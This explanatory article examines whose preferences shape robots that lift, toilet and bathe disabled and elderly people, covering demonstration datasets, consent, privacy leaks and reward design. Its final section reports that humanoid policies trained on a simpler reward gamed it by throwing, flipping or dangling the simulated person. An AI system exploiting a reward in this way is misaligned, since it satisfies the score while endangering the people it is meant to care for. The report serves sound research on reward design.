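# Whose preferences train robots for intimate care: transfers, toileting and bathing of disabled and elderly people

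## What do care robots do now, and how do people's preferences get into them?

Care robots help disabled and elderly people in everyday life, or help those who look after them. Many fetch things, give reminders or monitor people. A smaller number do intimate care, which involves touching or exposing the body, such as moving somebody from a bed to a wheelchair, helping them use the toilet or washing them. Japanese laboratories showed the first humanoid robots for lifting people between 2006 and 2015. Those robots moved along paths that engineers had set in advance. Some newer ones learn their movements from recordings of people or from practice in simulation. In both cases, somebody has to decide what counts as a good lift or a good wash, and that doesn't have to be the person being lifted or washed.

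A care home resident in her eighties, weak on her left side since a stroke, might wake at three in the morning needing the toilet. A robot can lift her quickly, which matters if she is about to lose control of her bladder, or slowly, which matters if her shoulder is stiff and she dreads falling. A tight grip will keep her from slipping but may bruise her thin skin. Raising her nightdress at the bedside saves a step, but waiting until she reaches the toilet keeps her covered on the way. The robot can announce every movement, or only the first because her roommate is asleep. It also needs a rule for when to stop. A shouted "no" is easier to interpret than a groan, a flinch or a hand pushing at the robot's arm, and stopping halfway through the lift leaves her hanging in the air. Force measurements help prevent bruising but help little with the other choices. Residents may also disagree about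 whether staying dry is worth a rougher lift.

The woman is the care recipient. Her caregiver is whoever gives the care, paid (a care worker, nurse or therapist) or unpaid (a relative or friend). The institution is the care home, hospital, agency or insurer that buys the robot and sets the rules for its use.

### What the help consists of

Care professionals use the term "activities of daily living" for the basic tasks of looking after oneself: bathing, toileting, dressing, transferring, grooming and feeding. A transfer is a move from one surface to another, such as from bed to wheelchair. What helping with each task involves depends on how much the person can still do.

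Someone who needs full help with a transfer cannot bear weight on her legs. Caregivers roll her onto her side, work a sling under her, roll her back, hook the sling to a hoist and guide her head and feet as the hoist moves her. Toileting may happen in bed, with a nappy or a bedpan. The caregiver undresses her, wipes and dries her, checks her skin and dresses her again. For a bath in bed, caregivers wash one limb at a time, holding up each arm and leg to reach underneath with a cloth.

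A person who needs partial help does much of the work of transfers, toileting and bathing herself. She sits up alone but wants a steadying hand while she stands and turns. She can use the toilet but needs help with her waistband, and she washes her own face and chest while a caregiver washes her back and feet. A machine that does the whole task stops her from doing the part she still can. *解决千万人「如厕难」，智能如厕机器人能否打开新赛道？*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes people in this group as unwilling to wear nappies or be treated as patients. According to the article, manufacturers have mostly overlooked them. They build wearable waste-collecting machines for people who never leave bed, and everyone else gets commode chairs and urinals.

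### What exists in late 2026

Each machine in daily use does one fixed job. Sling lifts carry a person's whole weight from a wheeled frame or a ceiling track. Sit-to-stand lifts help people who can bear some weight to get up. Both reduce strain on caregivers' backs, and both can injure people badly when staff misuse them. Devices for toileting and washing include wearable units, walk-in baths and many sensors. At a Tokyo equipment show in October 2026, the bed maker Paramount Bed displayed a detector for soiled nappies and a device that logs toilet visits, according to the Korean reporter 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]*.

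A toileting robot that went on sale in China on 24 November 2026 is another of these single-purpose machines, although it drives itself. Made by Yueban, a brand of the electronics company Topband, it looks like a chair with armrests. At the press of a button, it drives from its charging place to the bedside. After the user has sat down and used it, it drives to the bathroom, finds the toilet bowl, extends a pipe, grinds and pumps out the waste, and rinses itself. It costs 28,999 yuan, according to the business reporter 张 (2026), in *国内首款智能适老移动马桶落地、定价近3万元 跨界大军涌入银发赛道，适老科技“普惠”与落地仍需攻坚*.

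Yueban's trial in Hangzhou is small. 韩 (2026), in *智能机器人进入如厕照护现场 杭州养老机构试水“有尊严的照护”*, reports that Yueban shares one site with Nuanxinwo, a company that runs care homes in the city, and that their purchase agreement is so far only an intention. One user there, a woman in her nineties, had had the machine for a few days. Her daughter no longer walks her to the toilet but still does the transfer, helping her up and onto the seat. The article gives the daughter's views on lost time and getting back to sleep, but not the mother's views. According to Yueban, trials in several care homes saved staff almost 138 minutes of care work per day for each user who needs help with toileting around the clock. The article gives no comparable figure for how users found the seat.

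Robots that lift a person in their arms have a longer history but have achieved less in care homes. RI-MAN, which the Japanese research institute RIKEN presented in 2006, could pick up and hold a doll. Its successor RIBA could lift people weighing up to 61 kilograms, according to RIKEN's *New robot to reduce burden on care facilities* (2009). In *Realization and Safety Measures of Patient Transfer by Nursing-Care Assistant Robot RIBA*, Mukai, Hirano and colleagues (2011) reported using it to move a person from bed to wheelchair and back. Functional limits kept the first RIBA off the market, according to RIKEN's *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011). RIBA-II could crouch and raise 80 kilograms from a futon on the floor. These robots worked with a caregiver, who lifted the person's legs and made adjustments for their height, according to the short history of the field in *Into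 My Arms* by Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026).

The last robot in the series was ROBEAR, in 2015, which was 90 kilograms lighter than RIBA-II. A person still controlled it, using a tablet or guiding its arm by hand. Mukai, who led the project, said in CIO's *Japan's teddy bear nurse robot gets a softer touch* that a commercial machine would have to be much simpler and cheaper. RIKEN's *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015) acknowledged that no care facility had yet deployed a robot for lifting patients, and a later addendum reported that the research centre had closed that March. *CART-MPC* (2025), a paper on robot-assisted transfers, describes these robots as still not used in real care because of safety concerns and their size.

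It is hard to tell how close the tests came to real care. RIKEN's announcements call whoever the robot lifts a "patient", so it is unclear whether that person needed lifting. In a RIKEN video that CIO describes, men hug ROBEAR's head while it raises them, and a person who can hold on like that is easier to lift than one who cannot.

There is even less for bathing. *Manip4Care* (2025), a project on repositioning limbs so that a robot can wash or dress somebody in bed, cites early demonstrations in which a robot with a soft tool cleaned a person's arm, the easiest and least private part of the body to wash. Robots that people with dementia already live with tend not to touch them. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot in New Hampshire that reminds a man to eat and drink and waits for a yes before it plays an exercise video.

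Other research robots have handled only manikins, jointed dummies that stand in for patients. In November 2026, AIREC, a humanoid robot from Waseda University and its partners, moved a manikin from a bed to a wheelchair without human help. The research programme behind it aims to have a robot that can change nappies by 2030, according to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026).

Some laboratories use equipment to bear the person's weight and give the robot the fiddly parts. In *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024), a humanoid fetches a transfer device and uses it to move a patient to a wheelchair, while a remote operator takes over for tasks outside the routine. *CART-MPC* has a robot tie the straps of a lifting sling. The paper reports, based on input from "caregiving stakeholders", that the sling can often stay under the care recipient overnight, which would avoid a good deal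 of rolling and tugging. But whether to sleep on a sling is a question for the care recipient, and the term "stakeholders" covers people in quite different positions.

张 visited a large Shanghai trade fair in June 2026 and judged that most products in the sector did not yet provide core physical care. 凤凰网 lists humanoids from a Shenzhen company designed for toileting, bathing, feeding, transfers and dressing. It also mentions pilots of similar products in care homes and community centres, but gives no figures on who used them or how the pilots went.

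Few of the machines that touch people today learn how to touch them. An ordinary hoist learns nothing, and RIBA followed a preset path, using its sensors to adjust. The Yueban robot learns from a database of toilets in Chinese homes so that it can recognise the bowl and dock with it. The company reports a docking success rate of up to 100 percent in its own laboratory. The Japanese care robot Ena, still in development, is learning laundry and cleaning. Its maker said it wants Ena to take over work that care staff need not do in person. AIREC learned a whole lifting movement, which it has so far used on a dummy.

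### How a preference gets into a robot

A developer can record people doing a task and train the robot to repeat what they did. This is called imitation learning, and the recordings are called demonstration data. The training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. The demonstrator may be a nurse lifting a colleague or an engineer steering the robot's arms from across the room. Miller and colleagues cite robots that reproduce remotely steered manoeuvres for sitting somebody up in bed. The robot learns the demonstrators' habits along with the task, so if every demonstrator pulls up the nightdress at the bedside, the robot will too.

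Preference data are comparisons, ratings, rankings or comments that record which version of a robot's behaviour, such as a lift, somebody likes better. Training then pushes the robot towards the versions people preferred. It matters a lot whether the person judging a lift was watching it or being lifted, because a movement can look smooth and still hurt. When the care recipient cannot answer, someone else, called a proxy, may state preferences on her behalf.

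In reinforcement learning, the robot practises by trial and error, usually in simulation, and a formula called the reward function scores every attempt. This formula, often written by hand by an engineer, defines what the robot tries to achieve. Suppose it gives points for reaching the toilet quickly and carrying a woman steadily, but none for keeping her covered. The robot will then keep her covered only by accident.

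Machines that don't learn still have settings, such as lifting speed, voice volume and who may press the start button. Someone typically chooses these on the day of delivery. In a private flat, that can be the care recipient or her family. In a care home, it is more likely a manager, who picks the same settings for everybody on the corridor.

Corrections come last, during use, and the robot may obey them once or store them for further learning. RIBA-II shows how much a robot's hardware affects who can correct it. RIKEN put touch sensors on the chest and on the side of the arms facing the care recipient to measure the forces between her and the robot, and put others on the opposite side of the arms for the operator's commands. Care recipients do correct their caregivers, in words or by stiffening, leaning in or pushing away, but a robot can respond to these signals only if somebody has equipped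 it to detect them. The signals are usually called assent and dissent, meaning agreement or refusal shown in words or behaviour by a person who may lack the legal capacity to consent.

### Who has something at stake

The care recipient risks the most, because she can be dropped, bruised or exposed, but she may also have the most to gain. Miller and colleagues quote Henry Evans, who became mute and quadriplegic after a stroke in 2002, calling robots "the best hope for significant independence" for severely disabled people. A person with Parkinson's disease told 雷峰网 that they were afraid of needing help with everything, not of growing old.

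Caregivers want to protect their backs and their sleep, and they also have views about good care. RIKEN said that they lift patients an average of 40 times a day and that this is a major cause of lower back pain. Caregivers in the study *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) linked robots for mobility and for getting into bed with dignified care. They thought a machine could be less invasive than a human in physically sensitive situations, but still wanted people in charge of it. Care recipients may or may not share these beliefs about what feels invasive.

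According to 雷峰网, families who buy the toileting robot first ask whether it is safe and whether their relative will accept it, while institutions ask about reliability, upkeep, staff efficiency and fit with existing routines. The institutions' questions are reasonable, since they pay wages and are responsible for accidents, but a robot could meet all of these requirements and still be very uncomfortable to sit on. In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) warn against assessing the need for such machines by productivity and efficiency alone. They also list clinicians, health administrators and insurers separately, who do not always want the same thing from one purchase.

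The developer needs a product that sells and does not injure anyone, and decides which of the other parties to listen to. Yueban says that its staff visited 200 homes in 2022 and 2023, and that the design began with a relative's wish that the machine could come over by itself. Steering by camera would have been cheaper, but the company relied mainly on other sensors and keeps the machine's one downward-facing camera off while anybody is on the seat, because users must not feel watched, its general manager told 雷峰网. By the company's account, then, it put care recipients' interests ahead of cost, and it did so with one design decision. In a robot that learns by imitation, the corresponding decisions are spread across thousands of recorded movements, and the developer makes many of them at once by choosing who demonstrates.

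## Who gives the demonstrations, and on whose bodies?

So far the demonstrators are mostly therapists, nurses and laboratory colleagues, and they mostly handle manikins or healthy adults. One public dataset comes from a working nursing home, but the researchers put the sensors on the nurses and did not record how the residents moved. People who depend on intimate care have had almost no part in the recordings that robots might learn it from.

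### Therapists handling manikins

For *OpenRoboCare*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded 21 occupational therapists, clinicians who help people manage everyday tasks despite illness or disability. Nineteen were final-year students and two were licensed, and the most experienced had worked for more than 40 years. All 21 were women, aged 22 to 75. Each did 15 tasks once, on one of two manikins, which gave 315 sessions and 19.8 hours of data.

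Ten of the 15 tasks involve dressing or undressing. The rest are a sponge bath in bed, a bedpan, hair brushing and two transfers with a sling and a mechanical lift, from bed to wheelchair and back. For toileting, this dataset has 21 examples, each showing a therapist putting a bedpan under a dummy and removing it.

The researchers made five kinds of recording. Three cameras captured video and the distance to each point in view. Motion-capture cameras followed markers on the manikin and on the therapist's hat and gloves. Glasses tracked where she was looking, and a fabric skin with 44 sensors measured how hard she pressed. She also said aloud what she was doing, and therapists later divided each task into labelled steps.

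The heavier manikin is 1.85 metres tall and weighs 68 kilograms. The lighter one, a female figure 1.65 metres tall, weighs 17 kilograms, about as much as a four-year-old child. Each fabric sensor covers roughly the area of a paperback page, so it cannot distinguish a flat palm from a fingertip digging in.

Liang and colleagues designed the tasks with quadriplegia in mind, a condition in which people lose control of their limbs and trunk and need complete help. They acknowledge that their data cover only fully passive care recipients. They consider such cases common in occupational therapy and think the techniques should still be useful with people who can move a little. But a manikin is a poor stand-in even for someone who cannot move her arms or legs, because she may have muscle spasms and can usually tell the therapist if her hip hurts.

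### Volunteers who can wash themselves

*High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, recorded three clinicians washing six able-bodied volunteers with wet wipes. The clinicians were women aged 30 to 32 with experience of assisted bathing. The volunteers were three men and three women aged 22 to 31, who sat upright on a stool.

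The dataset contains 128 captures and 257,000 frames, or about 36 minutes at 120 frames a second. Arms appear more often than any other body part, and the face appears once. The hands are missing because they were hard to track. The chest and pelvis are missing because of ethics board restrictions, although people who need help with washing need it there.

The researchers varied the level of assistance and the washing pressure to cover a range of care. With "limited" assistance, the volunteer held up their own arm or leg, while with "full" assistance the clinician raised and lowered it, although the volunteer could have done so. Clinicians washed with "mild" or "strong" pressure and decided for themselves what those words meant.

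In many recordings of gentle washing, the pressure was too low to distinguish from electrical noise in the gloves, so most of the gentle washing was lost from the data. Lakshmipathy and colleagues recommend more sensitive equipment or, failing that, a focus on strong pressure. This is sensible engineering advice, but focusing on strong pressure would teach robots to wash people firmly because firm washing is easier to measure.

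*HHI-Assist* (Saadatnejad, Hosseininejad and colleagues, 2025), the largest set of transfer recordings, contains 908 acted clips, nearly all of one person helping another to stand up from a chair or sit up in bed. The participants were healthy colleagues from the laboratory, aged 21 to 50, who needed no experience of giving or receiving care. They watched a live demonstration, took a role each and copied it. An occupational therapist had shown the researchers which manoeuvres to use, but the researchers do not guarantee that the recorded versions are safe for clinical use.

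HHI-Assist is meant to predict how both people will move over the next second, so that a robot can adjust to the person it is helping. When a caregiver takes hold of a care recipient, she tenses her muscles for the lift, and the caregiver feels how much she can contribute. A manikin can't provide this exchange, so it is useful to have it recorded. But a healthy 30-year-old pretending to be weak will probably tense in the right places at the right moment, while someone with one-sided weakness after a stroke may not, and a robot that relies on her help could drop her.

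### Care at work and at home

In *SONAR, a nursing activity dataset with inertial sensors* (2023), Konak, Döring and colleagues recorded fourteen nurses, nine women and five men, during ordinary work at a care home in Potsdam, Germany. The nurses wore motion sensors on their wrists, ankles and waistbands for 61.7 hours in total, while an observer walked beside them and noted what they were doing. The team wanted to automate nursing paperwork, so the data offer little guidance on how to touch someone. They show how a nurse's wrist moves while she washes a resident in bed, but don't include the force she uses or anything about the resident.

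The labels also depend on which tasks nurses must document. About 24 of the 62 hours are labelled "null activity", a catch-all that includes tasks nurses need not document. It covers showering a resident, taking her to the bathroom, repositioning her and changing her catheter, along with phone calls and computer work. A system trained on these labels would learn to treat a shower and a phone call as the same activity.

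Some Japanese datasets cover toileting in more detail. *A stacked CNN and random forest ensemble architecture* describes one from a care unit at the Kyushu Institute of Technology, where eight people performed six nursing tasks five times each, including changing a nappy and cleaning the area. The sensors included motion capture and a phone in the chest pocket. The phone's data may be enough to recognise a nappy change, but not to teach a robot how to do one.

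Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech plan to give caregivers a more direct part in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*. They will recruit people who look after older adults, from doctors and nurses to relatives and neighbours, to teach a pair of robot arms by guiding them by hand over three visits to a house the university uses for research. One group gets training on the first visit, another skips it, and all of them choose their own tasks on the last visit. The tasks described so far are household ones, such as stacking plastic containers, and there are no results yet.

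A daughter who teaches a robot herself can show it how her mother likes things done, which a therapist with a manikin cannot do, but she is still a proxy for her mother. The researchers plan to measure how well the robot completes its tasks and what the caregivers think of teaching it, but their plan does not include asking the older adults whether the robot learned the right thing.

### How a recorded wipe becomes robot motion

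Lakshmipathy and colleagues recorded back washing and had a robot repeat it on a manikin. The robot replayed individual demonstrations rather than following a policy trained on many, but training such a policy would require much the same translation from a clinician's hand on one body to a robot's hand on another.

They started from the positions of the markers and from the pressure on 65 pads in each glove. Software fitted standard digital models of a body and a hand to the markers. At first the fingers came out twisted and the hand hovered above the skin, mainly because the hand model assumed bare hands and the clinicians wore gloves. The researchers gave the digital hand realistic joint limits and then adjusted its joint angles θ in every frame to make this sum as small as possible:

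$$\lambda_s \sum_i \lVert v_{b,i}-v_{c,i}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_j \lVert \theta-\theta_p\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_c \sum_i \lVert c_{h,i}-c_{b,i}\rVert^2$$

The $v$ term keeps the hand's surface close to the original estimate, and the $\theta_p$ term keeps the joints close to their estimated angles. The $c$ term pulls each glove pad that recorded pressure towards the skin it was touching. The λs are weights, set to 1, 50 and 40. In ten sample recordings, the median distance between pads and skin was 0.5 centimetres, compared with 1.7 for the standard method.

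Copying the path of the clinician's wrist did not work, because the robot arm had a limited reach and the path depended on the volunteer's shape and on how they moved in response to the washing. So the researchers stored each stroke as a sequence of places on the skin, using the small triangles that make up the surface of the digital body. A stroke up one person's back then corresponds to a stroke up anyone else's, whatever its shape or posture. They fitted a digital body to the manikin from video, laid the stroke on it and calculated which arm positions would bring the hand to the right places. To control the robot's soft hand, they chose 20 representative hand shapes, found the motor positions for each by trial, and blended these to approximate the shapes in between.

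The arm then played the movement at a twentieth of the original speed, so a capture of average length, 17 seconds, takes more than five and a half minutes. When the arm only followed its planned path, it often lost contact or pressed too hard, and the manikin shook. To correct this, the researchers put a pressure glove on the robot hand. The arm moved towards the body whenever the total pressure was below the clinician's, and away whenever it was above. That brought the pressure much closer to the human level, although the total can be correct while the pressure in one spot is too high. The correction also meant that if the robot's fingers curled under, the arm could keep pushing into the manikin to reach a pressure that the curled hand could not produce, so the researchers added a time limit.

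The robot learns where the clinician touched and roughly how hard she pressed, but not why. If she eased off because a volunteer shifted on the stool, the robot eases off at the same point on a manikin that has not moved. The volunteers moved a lot, both by choice and in response to the washing. The researchers say their system is not ready for people, mainly because no existing method tracks a person's shape and pose fast enough for the robot to respond.

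### What imitation inherits

In its simplest form, imitation learning looks for the policy π that minimises

$$\sum_t \lVert \pi(s_t)-a_t \rVert^2,$$

where $s_t$ is what the robot senses at moment $t$ and $a_t$ is what the demonstrator did. The formula rewards the robot for doing what she did in the same situation. Whether she did it for the care recipient's sake, for her own or out of habit makes no difference to the score.

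The therapists in OpenRoboCare had two ways of placing a bedpan. They could roll the manikin onto its side and slide the pan underneath, or bend its knees and lift its hips. Those who had the 68-kilogram manikin rolled it, because rolling takes less effort. A robot trained on their demonstrations would learn to roll heavy people. RIBA-II, a Japanese lifting robot from 2011, could raise 80 kilograms. A robot that strong doesn't need to save the effort, but it would still copy a habit that therapists developed to protect their backs.

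Whether the person on the bed would mind being rolled rather than lifted depends on her. Rolling puts her weight on one hip and shoulder and turns her bare back to whoever is on the other side of the bed. Lifting lets her stay on her back, but the therapist bends her knees and presses behind them, which could hurt if she has arthritis. Liang and colleagues describe a slow roll, in which the pelvis turns first and the head last, as particularly useful for people who get dizzy. So rolling, the robot's inherited habit, might suit her very well, but nobody will have chosen it for that reason.

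A developer also couldn't easily use the same data to teach the robot to lift the hips instead. If everyone with the heavy manikin rolled it, the examples of lifting come from the manikin that weighs as much as a small child, and the forces recorded would be far too small for an adult.

It is also unclear which side to roll her onto. The therapists showed no clear preference, even though all but one were right-handed. Liang and colleagues add that in clinical practice therapists also follow the care recipient's preferences about lifting. A manikin has no preferences, so the data don't include that part of the therapists' skill. A robot that faithfully copied the recordings might roll a woman with a bad left shoulder onto it about half the time.

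A robot could also learn its speed from the demonstrators. Liang and colleagues suggest that developers estimate how fast a robot should act from how quickly a therapist's eyes move from one part of the body to the next. The therapists also deliberately keep the time in the sling short, because hanging there is uncomfortable and puts stress on the body. Someone who dreads falling might still prefer a slower lift, but the data can't show this because the therapists were lifting a manikin.

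Recording reasons as well as actions would be an easy improvement, since the therapists were already describing what they did. If they had added "I'm rolling him because he's heavy" or "because she gets dizzy", a developer could tell which habits a strong robot can drop.

### The case for experts

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to start with professionals and dummies. Before rolling someone, an experienced therapist lines up the person's trunk so that an arm does not get trapped underneath. She knows that a delay can bring on dizziness or low blood pressure and that a badly placed seam can cause a pressure ulcer. The colleagues who acted in HHI-Assist did not need to know any of this. A robot that learned only from them might reproduce a movement that looks like a transfer but injures someone.

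Manikins also spare patients a lot of handling. To match OpenRoboCare, a disabled person would have to go through 315 filmed sessions of washing, dressing and lifting, many of them with students. And because the manikin is the same every time, researchers can compare one therapist with another.

Still, 19 of the 21 "experts" were students, so the label overstates their experience. Occupational therapy also differs from daily care. Therapists assess people and teach techniques, while care workers and relatives do most of the washing and toileting, often with the same person for years. A care worker may depart from the textbook because a particular resident hates having her face washed first. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that strategies can vary with the caregiver's build and might need to change again for a robot.

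The researchers' instructions also shape the demonstrations. In OpenRoboCare, they told the therapists to pat the manikin's skin gently during the bath to avoid discomfort and injury. This is probably good practice, but some people like to be scrubbed more firmly.

Demonstrations on manikins leave the largest gap in skills that depend on the other person's response. Liang and colleagues describe therapists reaching across to the far side of the body before a roll. The position is awkward, but it gives them more control and lets them watch for discomfort. A therapist can demonstrate the reach on a manikin, but not how she would respond to a grimace.

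### Why care recipients are missing

Some of the reasons are legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research with proper safeguards. A film of a nurse washing somebody would probably count as health data, because it will usually reveal that the person is ill or disabled. The law makes such recordings slower and riskier to collect, store and above all publish, though it does not forbid them.

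Many people who need intimate care have dementia and cannot give valid consent to research. In England and Wales, for example, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows researchers to include them only if the study concerns their condition or its treatment and would not work as well with people who can consent. Researchers must also ask someone who knows the person what he or she would have wanted, and must stop if the person appears to object. A developer would have trouble showing that people who can consent are less suitable for teaching a robot to wipe an arm. It would be easier to justify including people with dementia in a study of how people react when they no longer understand why someone is undressing them, since healthy volunteers can't supply that reaction.

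Ethics boards also worry that people may not be free to refuse. A resident who depends on a care home for every meal may not want to annoy its manager by refusing. Her signature on a consent form for the recording also does not establish that she agrees to be touched, and her willingness can change from one minute to the next.

In SONAR, the researchers avoided most of this by studying only the nurses, who gave written consent. The university's ethics committee approved the study. The paper reports no consent from the residents, although an observer with a phone camera was in the room while nurses washed and dressed them. The researchers did protect the residents in another way, by using an app that turned the video into a 17-point stick figure of the nurse.

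None of this explains why people who can consent are also missing. Quadriplegia, the condition for which Liang and colleagues designed their tasks, does not by itself affect the ability to make decisions. An adult with quadriplegia could agree to a recording of a transfer, fully dressed, and say afterwards which parts hurt. She might refuse, and sparing her the burden is a kind reason not to ask, but not asking also means that the developers have decided for her that her knowledge isn't worth the trouble. The simulated patients that many robotics laboratories use to get round the shortage can't provide that knowledge.

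### What happened to the Roomba pictures

The fear of leaks is well founded. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review revealed that private pictures taken by test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had ended up on social media, including one of a woman sitting on a toilet and another of a child. The OECD lists the leak in its database of AI incidents as *Roomba Test Robot Captures Private Images, Leading to Global Privacy Breach* (2022).

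The pictures leaked during labelling. The manufacturer, iRobot, needed people to mark the objects in its images so the robot could learn to recognise them, and it sent the images to outside firms, including Scale AI. In a 2020 project, gig workers in Venezuela labelled the images and shared at least 15 of them in online groups where they talked about their jobs.

iRobot's defence was that the pictures came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, and not from customers. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) looked at what testers had signed. The general agreement did mention machine learning and outside service providers. It did not say that strangers would look at the pictures. A spokesperson for iRobot replied that tests involving labelled images had their own specific terms. Nearly a dozen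 participants nonetheless told the magazine that they felt misled. One, who worked in IT, thought that the company had been open about collecting the data but objected to how it had handled them afterwards.

iRobot says the agreement encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from any room where the robot was running. That is at least possible with a vacuum cleaner, but in intimate care the person whose privacy is at stake can't be removed from the room, because the robot is there to touch her.

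Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy campaigner, pointed out to the magazine that the agreements left one person to consent for everyone in the home. That would be a bigger problem with a care robot, since the person who signs may be a son or a care home manager. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI after the reporters contacted it, but this did not recover the pictures.

### Remote operators in the home

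The newest household robots can send much more than still pictures. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, plans to deliver a humanoid called NEO to American homes by the end of 2026. Mielnik (2026) reports in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that human operators will control it at first. NEO is for chores such as folding laundry, and 1X does not present it as a care robot. But The Robot Report has suggested that the company place humanoids in homes for the elderly, with workers controlling them from miles away.

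Ynetnews' *NEO* explains that the official purpose of remote control is to gather data from real homes until the robot can manage alone, so the remote operator is the demonstrator. Buyers accept a "social contract", 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said in an interview quoted by Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025): "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better."

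1X's operators cannot take over the robot without the owner's approval, rings on its head change colour while they are in control, and the software can blur people. Owners can also put rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms off limits. According to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, the company says customers may opt out of helping to improve the robot and that it does not sell this data. Børnich has acknowledged that a security breach is always possible, The Jerusalem Post reports.

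These measures seem reasonable for unloading a dishwasher, but they would not work well for intimate care, most of which happens in bedrooms and bathrooms. To get remote-controlled help there, the owner has to let the operator use the robot in those rooms, which removes the main protection. Blurring would also have to be turned off, because an operator cannot guide a washcloth over a body she cannot see.

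The contract also relies on the buyer's consent. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) defines "you" as the individual who places the order, and that individual consents to the privacy policy. A woman whose daughter ordered the robot would not have agreed to either document. Under 1X's *Privacy Policy*, the company may pass information to the authorities when it believes in good faith that this is appropriate, or to another company in a merger or bankruptcy.

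### Can other sensors replace video?

Developers could avoid some of these risks by recording less. Depth cameras are the most obvious option because they measure distance and leave out colour and most facial detail. *OpenRoboCare Multi-Modal Expert Demonstration Dataset for Robot-Assisted Caregiving*, on the Registry of Open Data on AWS, lists depth maps for download alongside anonymised colour images. Shape may be most of what a robot needs to guide a hand around a body. But depth maps cannot show whether skin is clean or has a red patch that might become a pressure sore. They also still show the shape of a naked person's body.

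Thermal cameras work in the dark, which would help with care at night, and they too reveal less of a person's face and surroundings. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI*, tested how well seven AI models could interpret thermal video. The models usually recognised large movements but had trouble with small ones. One of the better models chose the correct action from 20 options in 52 percent of all clips, but in only 17 percent of clips of coughing, sneezing and yawning. Models also mistook staggering for ordinary walking. In a separate set of longer recordings, they correctly identified on average 59 percent more events from ordinary video than from thermal video.

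Some of the models were developed for robots, but none had extra training on these thermal recordings, and none of the recordings showed intimate care. Such training might improve the results a good deal. Even so, the mistakes are worrying in intimate care, because a robot that misses a movement as small as a flinch will carry on.

Touch sensors are the most private option, since pressure readings contain no picture. They also measure how hard the caregiver is pressing, which video cannot. But pressure readings are hard to interpret on their own. Lakshmipathy and colleagues found that squeezing the wipe could look like pressing on the skin, and that a drop in pressure could mean the clinician had let go or just eased off. They needed the motion data to tell these apart, and even then they could not always do so. Their gloves also could not distinguish pressing from rubbing, which matters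 for old, thin skin.

A developer could also film the care and keep only the positions of the joints, as the SONAR team did with the nurses. But the software first has to be trained to find the joints, and ordinary software is bad at this when two people are tangled up with a sling. On OpenRoboCare's bathing videos, an off-the-shelf program scored 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.78 after training on labelled images from five therapists. People made the labels by marking the manikin's joints on the images by hand. With a real care recipient, they would be looking at pictures of her in the bath, and those pictures could leak, as the Roomba pictures did during labelling.

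## What do designers decide when a robot learns in simulation?

When a robot learns in simulation through reinforcement learning, the developer decides what earns points, what kind of body the simulated person has and what that person can do. The robot practises on the simulated person and learns from its score. It doesn't need a demonstrator, so it doesn't learn therapists' habits, such as rolling heavy people to save effort. Training in simulation also doesn't require pictures of anyone in the bath.

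Miller and colleagues, who trained the Waseda humanoid AIREC in simulation, see an advantage in not having the robot copy the technique caregivers use to protect their backs. They also had an expert try to demonstrate the task by steering AIREC with a robotic puppet, but the manikin kept slipping faster than the expert could react.

### How AIREC learned to carry a body

AIREC's policy controls 35 separate movements of the robot's head, torso, arms, hands and wheeled base. In simulation, 2,048 copies trained at once and produced good lifts after about an hour on a single graphics card. The simulated person is made of spheres and cylinders and has 15 joints.

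Miller and colleagues first had to decide where the robot should hold this person. They marked five points on the body, at the shoulders, thighs and waist, and paired them with eight points on the robot. The robot's hands go to the person's left shoulder and left thigh, and its arms to the right shoulder and right thigh, as in a cradle carry. They write that they chose the pairs to give "a more comfortable transfer". They don't report asking any care recipient what is comfortable, and they did not measure comfort.

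The reward function has one part that guides the robot's search and another for finishing the job:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{guidance}} + R_{\text{task}}, \qquad R_{\text{guidance}} = R_{\text{reach}} + \sigma R_{\text{path}}$$

The reach term grows as the robot's eight points get closer to their partners on the body:

$$R_{\text{reach}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{d_i-b}{k}\right)\right]$$

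Here $d_i$ is the distance between the two points in a pair, $b$ allows for the thickness of the body, and $k$ sets how quickly the reward fades with distance. The path term rewards the robot for moving the person towards the wheelchair, but only as far as the gate σ allows:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1+e^{(d-0.3)/c}}$$

In this formula, $d$ is the widest gap, in metres, between the body and the robot's hands and lower arms, and $c$ sets how sharply σ falls as that gap widens. While the arms stay close, σ is near 1 and the robot is rewarded for transport. Once the gap is well beyond 30 centimetres, σ is near 0, so throwing the person at the wheelchair brings almost no reward.

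For comparison, the researchers also trained AIREC with a simpler reward, based only on how close its hands were to the body and how close the body was to the wheelchair. They repeated the training five times from different random starts. With the wheelchair nearby, the robot typically threw the person, dropped them into its other hand, or lifted them by one thigh or the head. With the wheelchair further away, one robot carried the person upside down by the ankles, two launched them overhead, one flipped them through a full circle, and one succeeded. With the full reward, every robot carried the person in nearly the same way.

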